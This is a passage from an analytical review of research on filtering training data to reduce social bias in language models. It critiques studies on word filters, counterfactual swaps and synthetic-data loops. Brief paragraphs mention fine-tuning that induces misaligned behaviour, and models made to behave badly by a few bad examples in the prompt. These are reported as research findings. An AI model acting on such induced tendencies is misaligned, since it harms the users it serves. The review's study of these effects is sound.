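One filter could produce most of these results at once. A model trained on less abuse may write less of it, prefer stereotyped sentences less often, and still be worse at interpreting African American English. Whether it counts as less biased depends on its use. Rude replies matter most in a chatbot that writes children's stories, while misinterpreting some people's complaints is the greater danger in a system that sorts complaints from the public.

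Trhlik and colleagues also deleted less text, removing 3.4% of their sentences and keeping the harmless ones around them. C4's blocklist deletes whole pages, which removes about a fifth of the text, much of it harmless. A word filter that worked sentence by sentence might therefore do less damage, but none of these researchers pretrained a model on text filtered that way.

The effect of scale is harder to judge because none of the models in the table has more than 1.5 billion parameters. Trhlik and colleagues argue that their small model is a good stand-in for BERT, because eight or so debiasing treatments changed the two models' bias and language scores in similar ways (a correlation of 0.98). But these treatments were for models that had already been pretrained, and a high correlation can easily arise from so few treatments. BERT is also tiny by current standards, and the researchers say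 that any promising method still needs testing on larger models.

There is some evidence that filtering matters less as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), large models with enough training did best on unfiltered web text, and even benefited from text usually considered poor. This suggests that a blocklist might hurt a large model more than a small one, but the study was about quality, not bias, so it doesn't show whether the large model would end up more or less prejudiced. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which tested strict quality filters on German text, lists bias and toxicity among the things it did not evaluate.

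### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked much better at limiting what models know about biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter relied only on a list of technical terms and deleted every document containing at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

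The resulting models did badly on questions about dangerous biology but as well as before on everything else the researchers tested. They also resisted relearning the topic during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times as much training as models made safe after pretraining could resist.

Filtering out toxic text hasn't had such lasting effects. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on data filtered for harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt with further training than unfiltered ones, and a few examples of bad behaviour in the prompt could make them behave badly too.

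O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and tendencies. Knowledge, such as which mutation makes a virus spread through the air, is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model can't work it out without them. A tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, needs no precise facts, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. On this view, the argument that a model must understand bad behaviour to avoid it applies only to tendencies.

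Most social bias seems to be a tendency rather than knowledge, since a model can pick it up from thousands of inoffensive sentences. But some prejudice depends on knowledge, such as the plot of an antisemitic hoax or the meaning of an obscure slur. If this distinction is right, a word filter could fairly durably remove a model's knowledge of hoaxes and rare slurs, but would do much less to stop it from assuming that nurses are women.

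Longpre and colleagues found that their filtered models remained slightly worse at recognising abuse even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. This fits the idea that recognising abuse takes knowledge of what it looks like.

The distinction is still a hypothesis and was proposed as speculation. The biology and toxicity experiments used different models, filters and attacks, so the contrast could have other causes. The distinction concerns how long a filter's effect lasts, so it doesn't conflict with the fall in bias that Trhlik and colleagues found. They measured bias only during pretraining and didn't train the filtered model on ordinary text afterwards to see whether the bias came back.

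## Does fine-tuning on filtered text correct a model that is already biased?

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model, so many would instead filter the much smaller dataset they use for fine-tuning. There is little evidence that this corrects a model that is already biased. In the most careful test so far, models often looked less biased after fine-tuning on debiased text, but they usually improved as much or more after fine-tuning on the original text.

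### Why deleting stereotypes may not undo them

Models learn stereotypes early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured bias in more than 780 versions of language models saved at different points in training. In a one-billion-parameter model, bias rose most steeply during the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed fairly level through the rest of pretraining and all later training. The later training was not designed to remove stereotypes, so the result shows only that they persist when training does not target them.

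Deleting biased sentences from a fine-tuning dataset is a weak way to target them. Suppose a pretrained model gives "she" a probability of 90% and "he" 10% when a sentence refers back to a nurse. The fine-tuning dataset has 100 such sentences, 90 of them with "she". In standard training, the initial push away from "she" is proportional to:

push = n × (p − q)

Here n is the number of such sentences, p is the model's probability for "she", and q is the share of those sentences that contain "she".

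| Change to the dataset | Sentences left | With "she" | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Delete every sentence about nurses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete 10 openly stereotyped remarks, all with "she" | 90 | 80 | 1 |
| Delete all 90 sentences with "she" | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Change "she" to "he" in 40 sentences | 100 | 50 | 40 |

Deleting every sentence about nurses removes all the stereotypes from the fine-tuning dataset but doesn't change the model's preference. Changing 40 pronouns has a much larger effect, because it gives the model examples that contradict what it has learned. Deletion has more effect in pretraining, because the original sentences would give a new model with no preference (p = 50%) a push of 40 towards "she", which deletion would prevent.

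This example ignores anything the model learns about nurses from other sentences, but it is consistent with an experiment on toxic comments by Baksi and colleagues. In that experiment, deleting comments with identity terms reduced bias only in a version of BERT that had not been pretrained.

### Finding and removing stereotyped sentences

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the idea on newer and larger models. They started with Small Heap, a 50-million-token collection of news, Wikipedia articles and other web pages. They used word lists only to find sentences that mention a group, then had language models judge which of those sentences were stereotyped. This makes their method more selective than a word filter.

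To build the lists, the researchers had GPT-4.1 suggest words for each group, dropped those that didn't occur in the text, and had a person check the rest. Each word had to name the group clearly and carry no stereotype, so "nurse" could not count as a female word. The final gender list had 142 pairs, such as "king" and "queen", and matched 509,658 sentences. The method checks one sentence at a time, so it can miss a stereotype that spans two sentences, as in "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers".

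The lists also supply the counts for the Demographic Representation score, which measures how unevenly a text mentions M groups:

DR = ½ × Σ |share of mentions that go to group i − 1/M|

Small Heap has 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones, or 71.6% and 28.4%, so its score is ½ × (0.216 + 0.216) = 0.216. Equal numbers would score 0. The maximum for M groups is 1 − 1/M, or 0.5 for two groups. (The paper gives the maximum as 1/M, but its own score for five religions is 0.41, which is more than 1/5.) Like other counts of representation, the score does not distinguish between female words in an insult to a woman and those in her biography.

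In the stereotype filter, a small model first flags sentences that express a belief about a group's traits or behaviour. A larger model then labels features of the wording, such as whether the sentence is about a whole group or one person, and whether it describes a lasting trait or a single act. A formula fitted to human ratings turns these features into a score from 0 to 1, and the filter deletes sentences that score above a threshold.

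On 237 sentences from StereoSet, which people wrote as test items, the filter was right 93.1% of the time. On 134 real sentences from Small Heap, it was right 79.9% of the time, even with the threshold that worked best on those same sentences. Only about 30 of the 134 were stereotypes, so a filter that deleted nothing would have been right about 77% of the time. The published averages imply that the filter caught 18 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 15 other sentences.

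Görge and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which several models disagreed, so these were probably harder than most. The method was still the most accurate of the four they compared. But on the full dataset, it removed some text that it clearly should have kept, such as "he's a muslim somali immigrant".

For gender, the filter deleted 13,452 sentences, or 2.6% of those that mentioned men or women. The researchers then changed male words to female ones in many of the remaining sentences. This is a one-sided form of counterfactual augmentation, since the new sentences replace the old ones and the swaps go in only one direction. A simple version changed 189,667 sentences, while a more careful version, in which a language model checked each swap for grammar and sense, changed 80,279.

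The careful version lowered the Demographic Representation score from 0.216 to 0.080. Deleting sentences can't have contributed much to this drop. Even if all the deleted sentences had been about men and each had contained a typical number of gendered words, deleting them would have lowered the score only to about 0.21.

### Gains that disappear against a second baseline

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the debiased text: Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, where B stands for billions of parameters. As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of original text about men and women. Many earlier studies had compared a debiased model only with the untouched original. If both fine-tuned models improve equally, the improvement can't be attributed to the debiasing.

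The table shows the results for the largest model. RedditBias compares how predictable Reddit comments about different groups are to a model, and HONEST measures how often the model produces hurtful completions for sentences about people. The BBQ column shows gender bias on ambiguous questions. The last column shows accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

| Llama 3.1 8B | RedditBias (ideal 0) | HONEST (lower is better) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50%) | BBQ (ideal 0) | HellaSwag |
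|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −4.75 | 0.147 | 64.1% | 0.112 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned on original text | −1.16 | 0.124 | 60.3% | 0.016 | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned on debiased text, careful swaps | −1.55 | 0.121 | 62.5% | 0.077 | 54.6% |

The debiased model did better than the untouched model on all four bias tests. It did worse than the model fine-tuned on original text on three of them and barely better on the fourth, HONEST. Across the three models and four tests, the careful version beat the untouched model in 9 of 12 comparisons, but beat the model fine-tuned on original text in only 4. The simple version beat them in 8 and 4 comparisons, respectively.

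Many of the differences are small. The CrowS-Pairs scores are consistent with a test of 320 sentence pairs, which would mean that the debiased 8B model preferred the stereotype in only seven more pairs than the model trained on the original text. Görge and colleagues appear to have trained each version only once, and chance can easily produce a difference of that size. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, and the models' CrowS-Pairs scores varied by up to 3.9 percentage points. Scores probably vary less between fine-tuning runs, but Görge and colleagues didn't measure this. The tests found no consistent benefit from debiasing, but they don't show that it made the models worse.

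Ordinary text may have made a model look less biased partly because the model lost ability, as its accuracy on HellaSwag fell by more than six points. Trhlik and colleagues found the same pattern in their small models, where those that were worse at language had lower bias scores.

The fine-tuning method may also have limited the effect. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA takes little computing power and helps preserve the model's existing abilities, but it might also preserve its stereotypes. Full fine-tuning or a larger dataset could give a different result.

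### More women in every job

A simpler test showed a clearer effect. Görge and colleagues had the models complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a", 100 times for each of 20 jobs. They applied the Demographic Representation score to the gendered words in the answers. The table shows their scores converted to the percentage of those words that were female, for ten stereotypically female jobs and ten stereotypically male ones.

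| Version | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 78% / 36% | 73% / 25% | 71% / 21% |
| Original text | 85% / 29% | 72% / 19% | 60% / 20% |
| Gender-neutral rewrite | 86% / 46% | 66% / 22% | 55% / 23% |
| Debiased text, careful swaps | 95% / 65% | 87% / 51% | 74% / 47% |

After training on the debiased text, the two Llama models wrote about male and female engineers almost equally often. But all three models became more likely to portray nurses and secretaries as women, which was already the stereotype. Görge and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute it to the swaps, which turned men into women but never the reverse, and to the removal of strong stereotypes. The text therefore gave the models few new examples of male nurses.

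The debiased text weakened the link between gender and job. In the 8B model, the gap between male and female jobs was 40 percentage points after training on original text and 27 after training on debiased text. The gap also narrowed in the smaller models, although in Qwen3 this is partly because a figure of 95% leaves little room to rise. The debiasing would look like a near-complete success if measured only on the male jobs, and like a failure if measured only on the female jobs.

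How much the filter contributed is unknown, because no model was trained on text that had been filtered but not swapped. The careful version swapped six times as many sentences as the filter deleted, and the simple version swapped 14 times as many. Deletion also adds no mentions of women, so the swaps probably caused most of the shift. Görge and colleagues suspect that filtering a small fine-tuning dataset may be inadequate without enough examples that contradict the stereotype. Testing this would require training one more model of each size on the filtered text alone.

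### Deletion on its own

An older experiment did isolate the effect of deletion, though for a narrower task. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise toxic tweets and tried to stop it from flagging harmless ones that mention minorities or are in African American English. They kept only a third of the training tweets, chosen in several ways. One method kept the tweets that were hardest for a model to classify, on the theory that easy tweets teach shortcuts such as "a swear word means abuse". As a control, they kept a random third.

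Choosing the hardest third of the data reduced the correlation between identity terms and the toxic label from 0.045 to 0.008, while choosing a random third reduced it only to 0.035. The classifier improved by less. It wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless tweets with identity terms, compared with 9.3% when trained on the random third and 10.2% when trained on all the data. It still wrongly flagged 62% of harmless tweets with swear words, down from 65% when trained on all the data.

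The easiest third gave the opposite result. Its correlation between identity terms and toxicity was higher than in the full data (0.077), but the classifier trained on it wrongly flagged only 5.9% of harmless tweets containing those terms. That classifier was also somewhat less accurate across all tweets with those terms, so it was not simply fairer. Still, a developer who measured only the training data would have ranked the two filters in the wrong order.

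The results for dialect and race were weaker still. The last column below shows how much more often each classifier flagged tweets by African American authors than by white ones, in a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Training tweets | Correlation of dialect with toxic label | Harmless tweets in dialect flagged | Gap between authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
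| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 5.0 points |
| Hardest third | 0.29 | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| All, with 954 labels corrected | 0.35 | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

The filter made the classifier a little fairer to African American English, but not to African American authors. Correcting labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite tweets in white-aligned English and changed a "toxic" label to "harmless" if a classifier no longer rated the rewritten tweet as toxic. They warn against using this method in practice, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English. Still, the result suggests that many of the biased examples were harmless tweets with the wrong label, which a filter can remove but not correct.

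*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar comparison on larger models, although it concerns misaligned behaviour and not social bias. The researchers forecast which of 1,000 fine-tuning examples would cause such behaviour, deleted 244 based on those forecasts, and compared this with deleting 244 at random. The filter did better on models from Qwen and Nemotron, but random deletion did better on GPT-4.1. Random deletion also did better on GPT-4.1 with a second, independent selection, so an unlucky choice of examples probably wasn't the cause. All the models fine-tuned after deletion did better than those fine-tuned on the unfiltered data, so without the random control the filter would have seemed to work on GPT-4.1 too.

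### Fine-tuning on contrary examples

Examples that contradict a stereotype can change a pretrained model much more. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on StereoSet sentences in which an anti-stereotyped word replaced the stereotyped one. They compared this with unlearning, which trains a model to make the stereotyped sentences less probable and the swapped ones more probable. The ideal score on both tests below is 50%.

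| Model and test | Untouched | Swapped sentences | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, StereoSet | 65.2% | 47.6% | 49.9% |
| Mistral 7B, CrowS-Pairs (gender) | 63.0% | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, StereoSet | 67.7% | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, CrowS-Pairs (gender) | 60.3% | 40.1% | 49.6% |

The large drops on StereoSet are partly due to the training sentences coming from another part of the same benchmark. On CrowS-Pairs, swapping changed Mistral's score only a little and moved Llama's well past neutral. Liu and colleagues also did not compare these models with one fine-tuned on ordinary text. Unlearning did better on CrowS-Pairs, but it requires the stereotyped sentences as examples of what to avoid, so a developer who had deleted them would have to find them again.

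Swapping has also lowered gender bias during pretraining. In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues changed pronouns in part of a model's data and repeated that stretch of training. In fine-tuning, however, swapping often makes a model's language worse. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) addressed this by filtering out the swapped sentences whose meaning was most ambiguous, which helped preserve fluency and made the debiasing more effective.

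Neutral rewriting, such as replacing "he" and "she" with "they", seems to leave the assumption that people are men largely intact. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) reports tests of GPT-2 models fine-tuned on such text. The models accepted "they" for one person much more readily, but still gave masculine words the highest probability after a neutral noun. In the job test, neutral rewriting brought the 8B model close to balance on nurses and secretaries, but 77% of its gendered words for engineers and the other stereotypically male jobs were still male.

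## Did the same filter help at one level of bias and hurt at another?

In one small experiment, the same filter appeared to help at one level of bias and hurt at another. When Kattamuri and colleagues filtered synthetic data, their final bias score fell by 43% for data that began with little bias, doubled for data that began with a moderate amount, and stayed the same for the most biased data. But they report only one result for each version and never compared the filter with random deletion, and their score may not measure stereotyping at all. The study therefore only suggests that the initial level of bias caused the different results.

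### How the experiment worked

The researchers studied what happens to gender bias when a model keeps writing new training examples from its own earlier ones. Google's Gemma-2-2b-it turned 50 instructions into 6,250 over three generations, writing five new ones from each instruction every time. They never retrained the model, so only the text could change.

They drew the first instructions from a list of 12 stereotypically female jobs, 12 stereotypically male jobs and 20 neutral prompts, and mixed them to reach target bias levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At each level they tried four strategies.

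| Strategy | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Let the model write without interference |
| Filter | Deleted instructions with an explicit bias score above 0.4 |
| Gender swapping | Paired each gendered instruction with its opposite, such as "male nurse" or "female engineer" |
| Size-matched control | Added neutral instructions until the dataset was as large as the gender-swapped one |

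Gender swapping is a form of counterfactual augmentation. The researchers tracked explicit bias (stereotyped pronoun-job pairs divided by gendered instructions) and embedding bias (the share of instructions clearly closer to one gender's average than to the other's), and added a third measure:

downstream bias = |p(male) − p(female)|

The downstream score comes from a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained to predict from an instruction's embedding whether the instruction was associated with men or women. The two values of p are the classifier's probabilities. This is a weak sense of "downstream", because nobody trained a language model on the instructions or gave the classifier a task a user would care about.

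### The results

| Downstream bias | Initial level 0.1 | Initial level 0.3 | Initial level 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Filter | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Gender swapping | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Size-matched control | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.219 |

On average, the filter lowered the score by only 7%. Gender swapping lowered it at all three levels, by 98.8%, 93.6% and 31.6%, which average 75%. The paper's headline figure of 91% is higher because it compares the average scores with and without swapping, which gives the low-bias data the most weight.

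Kattamuri and colleagues suggest that filtering "may also remove valid data and reduce sample diversity", and that this makes its results unstable. That is plausible, since word filters delete a lot of harmless text. But the researchers did not measure diversity, and they describe the filter as working "while maintaining data diversity". Calculating distinct-n or the Vendi Score for a few thousand short instructions would have taken little compute.

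They also don't report how many instructions the filter deleted, or whether it ran after every generation or only at the end. The timing could matter a lot, because if the filter ran each time, every instruction it deleted from the first generation would also have kept 25 descendants out of the final dataset.

The explanation also fits the results poorly. At the highest level of bias, more than half of the gendered instructions were stereotyped, so the filter should have had the most to delete and the loss of diversity should have done the most damage. Instead, the filtered and unfiltered scores were identical to three decimal places. A benefit and a harm could have cancelled out, but an exact tie is odd, and a filter that deleted nothing would also produce one. At the lowest level, the size-matched control tied exactly with the unfiltered data. The paper doesn't discuss either tie.

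Bias can also change a lot without much loss of variety, so a shift in bias is not by itself evidence of lost diversity. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly retrained a model with half a billion parameters on biographies it had written. It became worse at recognising women in some occupations and men in others, while the variety of its vocabulary changed comparatively little. They didn't test a filter.

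### A score that may not measure stereotypes

The formula for downstream bias does not specify when the averaging happens. The researchers may have calculated the difference for each instruction and then averaged the differences. In that case, the score measures how sure the classifier is. Gender swapping should then have scored high, because they report that it produces two clearly separated clusters of male and female instructions, but it scored almost zero.

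The results make more sense if the researchers averaged the probabilities first. A standard logistic regression gives each class an average probability equal to that class's share of the training examples, so the score would be little more than the gap between the shares of male and female instructions. A dataset in which every instruction fits a stereotype could then score lower than one in which none does. For example, 100 instructions about male engineers and 100 about female nurses would score 0, while 70 about female engineers and 30 about male nurses would score 0.4.

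On this reading, gender swapping automatically gets a downstream bias score near zero, because every gendered instruction gains a partner of the opposite gender. Swapping raised embedding bias while nearly eliminating downstream bias, which the researchers call a paradox. The two results would be compatible if the embedding score measures how far apart the two groups are and the downstream score measures whether they are the same size.

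This reading would also explain why unfiltered downstream bias was lowest where the initial bias was highest. The explicit scores of the starting instructions were 0.200, 0.467 and 0.542, which match 1/5, 7/15 and 13/24 to three decimal places. That suggests the three datasets began with 5, 15 and 24 gendered instructions. The list contained 24 gendered jobs, 12 for each gender, so the most biased dataset may have used all of them and started out balanced between genders. The least biased dataset would have had five gendered instructions, which can't be split evenly. A 3–2 split gives a gap of 0.2, and a 4–1 split gives 0.6.

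The embedding scores support this reconstruction. The published starting score at the highest level is 0.273. If each instruction counts as either biased or not, 50 instructions can't produce that score, but 12 out of 44 can, and 44 is the length of the whole list. The "0.6" dataset may therefore have been smaller and less biased than its label implies.

If the score does measure a gap in numbers, the filter's effect would depend on which gender lost more instructions. For example, 57 male instructions and 43 female ones have a gap of 0.14. Deleting 6 male and 14 female instructions raises the gap to 0.275, almost exactly the increase in the table. Deleting 17 male and 3 female ones, also 20 deletions, lowers it to zero. Both changes can happen without any change in how stereotyped the remaining instructions are.

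### Could the differences be chance?

Gemma's output was partly random (temperature 0.7), so a second run would have produced different instructions and scores. Kattamuri and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars for downstream bias. They tested embedding bias for significance and found no detectable difference between any of the strategies and unfiltered data (p = 0.809 for the filter, 0.800 for gender swapping and 0.394 for the control). They ran no such test on the downstream scores, which they describe as showing large practical effects.

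The control shows roughly how much the downstream score can change without filtering. At the highest level of bias, adding neutral instructions raised the score from 0.057 to 0.108, an 89% increase. The researchers attribute a similar increase, 99%, to the filter at the middle level. But the filter raised the score by 0.138 and the control raised it by 0.051, so the control doesn't prove that chance could have produced the filter's whole effect.

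It is also the wrong control for a filter, because it matches the size of the gender-swapped dataset, which was larger than the unfiltered one, whereas filtering makes a dataset smaller. Scores from smaller datasets usually vary more. A proper control would delete the same number of instructions at random, ideally many times, to show how often the score rises or falls as much as it did with the filter.

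Chance variation is a common problem in this field. *Directional Bias Amplification*, a 2021 study of image classifiers, warned that fairness scores often vary greatly between training runs. It also surveyed 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 reported a fairness result without error bars. When *GRADIEND* (2025) added confidence intervals to a comparison of debiasing methods for language models, the existing methods looked less clearly effective than earlier research had suggested.

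*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, suggests as a rule of thumb that a difference between two single runs should be taken seriously only if it exceeds 2.77σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs. The filter's increase of 0.138 would pass only if σ were below 0.05, and its drop of 0.183 at the lowest level only if σ were below 0.066. Nobody has measured σ for this experiment. The drop of 0.419 from gender swapping at the lowest level is much more reliable, because it would pass with any σ below 0.15. At the highest level, swapping lowered the score by only 0.018, less than the control changed it.

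### Does bias settle at a fixed level?

The study's other main claim is that the model's writing returns to a natural level of bias, which Kattamuri and colleagues put at 0.11 to 0.13 on the embedding measure. Data that starts below this range should become more biased, and data that starts above it should become less biased. If they are right, cleaning the first batch of synthetic data would have only a temporary effect, and a developer would need to change the model or keep intervening. The table shows the unfiltered runs.

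| Measure | Initial level | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Embedding | 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| Embedding | 0.6 | 0.273 | 0.241 | 0.226 | 0.203 |
| Explicit | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.342 |
| Explicit | 0.3 | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.579 |
| Explicit | 0.6 | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

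The embedding scores moved closer together, but only the least biased dataset ended inside the claimed range of 0.11 to 0.13. The middle dataset finished just above it, and the most biased one finished far above it at 0.203, though its score was still falling. The explicit scores also moved closer together, but they ended far from that range, and two of the three rose.

A study of a different question shows how to test such a claim. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models rewrite or continue a text 50 times in a row, each time starting from the previous version. They tested six models with 20 starting texts and five repeats of each, and tracked properties such as toxicity and length. Then they fitted a line:

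final score = a + s × initial score

If s is 0, every text ends up in the same place. If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process brings texts steadily closer to an equilibrium at a / (1 − s). If s is 1 or more, they don't converge.

Fitting this line to the three embedding results from Gemma gives an s of 0.48 and an equilibrium of 0.12, which is inside the claimed range. So the most biased dataset may just have needed more generations. On this line, its bias would fall to 0.13 after about nine more, when the dataset would contain about 12 billion instructions unless the researchers kept only a sample.

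Three points are far too few to rely on, however. The 95% confidence interval for s runs from about −1.3 to 2.3, so there may be no equilibrium. The same method puts the equilibrium for explicit bias at about 0.64, higher than any score in the table.

Perez and colleagues found an equilibrium for every combination of model, task and property they tested, so the general idea is credible. But the equilibrium varied between models, and outputs moved towards it more strongly when the instructions left the model more freedom. They didn't measure gender bias. Even if Gemma has a natural level of bias, that level is probably specific to one model and one way of prompting it, and Kattamuri and colleagues accept that their figure may not hold for other models.

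The evidence for an equilibrium is weaker for a different process, retraining a model on its own text. Proskurina and colleagues had their model complete real biographies from their opening words, then trained it on the results, for five rounds. Their score for the gap in recognising men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 20.4 by the fourth round and was 19.4 after the fifth. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 by the second round and then fell back to 13.5, although the model was also losing accuracy by then. The share of stereotyped choices on CrowS-Pairs fluctuated without a clear trend.

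Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, studied loops in which how a model treats its users also affects what data it receives next. One kind of bias increased and another decreased, so whether bias grows, shrinks or settles seems to depend on what researchers measure and whether they retrain the model.

### Has anyone repeated the filtering experiment?

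The study appears to have no replication and no later version with more runs. It came out in November 2025 and was accepted for *Shaping Responsible Synthetic Data in the Era of Foundation Models*, a workshop at the AI conference AAAI in January 2026. The workshop limited papers to four pages plus appendices, which may be why so many details are missing. The copy that Kattamuri and colleagues posted on a second preprint server has the same tables and no error bars.

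The closest independent test comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. (They are not the team that added 4chan text to C4.) They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of real text and biased synthetic text, with the biased text making up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the data. Unlike the Gemma study, theirs tested what the trained model did, including which job candidates it chose and what salaries it recommended.

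One of Li and colleagues' remedies replaced words that name a group, such as "Arabic", with a blank. Like a word filter, it targets listed words, but it keeps the rest of the text. It helped noticeably when 5% of the data was biased and helped less as that share rose. Li and colleagues think that blatant terms cause most of the harm at low levels of bias, while subtler bias, which blanking can't remove, matters more at high levels.

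That agrees with the Gemma result at the lowest level, where the filter helped, but it doesn't support the doubling at the middle level. The two scales also aren't equivalent, since one counts biased synthetic texts and the other was a target for the starting instructions.

Li and colleagues also found that the same kind of biased data could shift different models in opposite directions. In Llama and four Qwen models, it raised recommended salaries more for men than for women. In a DeepSeek model, it raised them more for women, and in a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men. Even if repeated runs confirmed the pattern in Gemma, a filter could have a different effect on another model.

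## Why might a filter's effect depend on how biased the data was to begin with?

The initial bias level affects how much text a filter deletes, which groups lose the most text, and whether later training undoes the change. If the filter removes a larger share of stereotyped text than of valid text, deletion alone can't make the data more stereotyped. In that case, a harmful result must have another cause, such as uneven deletion between groups, a model that exaggerates whatever is left, or chance.

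### The arithmetic of deletion

Suppose a filter deletes 60% of stereotyped sentences and wrongly deletes 10% of the rest. The table shows its effect on 1,000 sentences at three initial proportions of stereotyped sentences.

| Stereotyped at first | Stereotyped sentences deleted | Valid sentences deleted | Valid share of deletions | Sentences left | Stereotyped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
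| 10% | 60 | 90 | 60% | 850 | 4.7% |
| 30% | 180 | 70 | 28% | 750 | 16% |
| 60% | 360 | 40 | 10% | 600 | 40% |

At the lowest level of bias, most of the filter's deletions are mistakes because the data contains much more valid text than biased text. At the highest level, 90% of deletions are correct, but many stereotypes remain.

If b is the initial stereotyped share, c the share of stereotyped text that the filter catches, and f the share of valid text that it wrongly deletes, then:

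new share = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of stereotyped sentences divided by the number of valid ones. The filter keeps 1 − c of the first and 1 − f of the second, so:

new odds = old odds × (1 − c) / (1 − f)

In the example, the filter multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, at every initial level. With fixed rates, the multiplier is below 1 whenever c is greater than f, so the filter lowers the stereotyped share at every initial level, and it raises the share at every level if c is smaller than f.

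The size of the benefit depends on how biased the data was to begin with. As the initial level rises, the filter reduces the share by more percentage points (5.3, 14 and 20 at the three levels) but by a smaller proportion of its initial value (53%, 47% and 33%). Either measure alone could mislead about where the filter works best.

The filter's rates might also change with the level of bias. If heavily biased data contained subtler stereotypes, a word filter would catch fewer of them, and c could drop below f. But the resulting harm would usually be small. If 30% of sentences were stereotyped, a filter that caught 5% of them and deleted 10% of valid sentences would raise the stereotyped share only to 31%. A filter that caught no stereotypes would have to delete 71% of the valid text to raise that share from 30% to 60%.

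Lost valid text doesn't explain why the filter tested by Kattamuri and colleagues did worst at the middle of three levels of initial bias, either. In the table, deletions of valid text are highest at the lowest level, and total deletions are highest at the highest level.

### When one group loses more text

A filter can reduce stereotypes about a group and still leave too little text about it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentences about surgeons, 900 about men and 100 about women. Sixty of the sentences about women are stereotyped, such as a remark that a woman is too emotional to operate. A filter deletes 90% of the stereotyped sentences and 10% of the rest.

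Suppose a dataset has 900 sentences about male surgeons and 100 about female surgeons, and 60 of the sentences about women are stereotyped. A filter that removes 90% of the stereotyped sentences and 10% of the others leaves 810 sentences about men and 42 about women, 6 of them stereotyped. The stereotyped share of the sentences about women falls from 60% to 14%, but women's share of all the sentences also falls, from 10% to 4.9%, so a model trained on the filtered data may associate surgeons with men more strongly. If only 10 of the 100 sentences about women had been stereotyped, the filter would have left 82 of them, and women's share would have been 9.2%.

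Filtering can make the data more or less balanced, depending on which group was in the majority. Suppose a filter runs on a dataset with 550 sentences about women and 450 about men, a gap of 10 percentage points, and only the sentences about women contain stereotypes.

| Stereotyped share of sentences about women | Left about women | Left about men | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 451 | 405 | 5.4 points |
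| 30% | 363 | 405 | 5.5 points |
| 60% | 231 | 405 | 27.4 points |

The filter removes stereotypes at all three levels, but it roughly halves the gap at the two lower levels and nearly triples it at the highest. A score that measured the balance between men and women would therefore show a benefit at the lower levels and harm at the highest. With different starting numbers, the harm could occur at the middle level instead.

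Real word lists also delete text about some groups at higher rates than others. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark, this barely changed women's share of all mentions. Uneven deletion is more dangerous in a small dataset where much of the text about one group matches the filter, which could easily happen with synthetic instructions about jobs.

### When the model has a bias of its own

If a model writes each new batch of data from the previous one, its own tendencies gradually replace those of the starting text. A simple illustration assumes that each generation moves part of the way towards a fixed level:

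next share = r + s × (current share − r)

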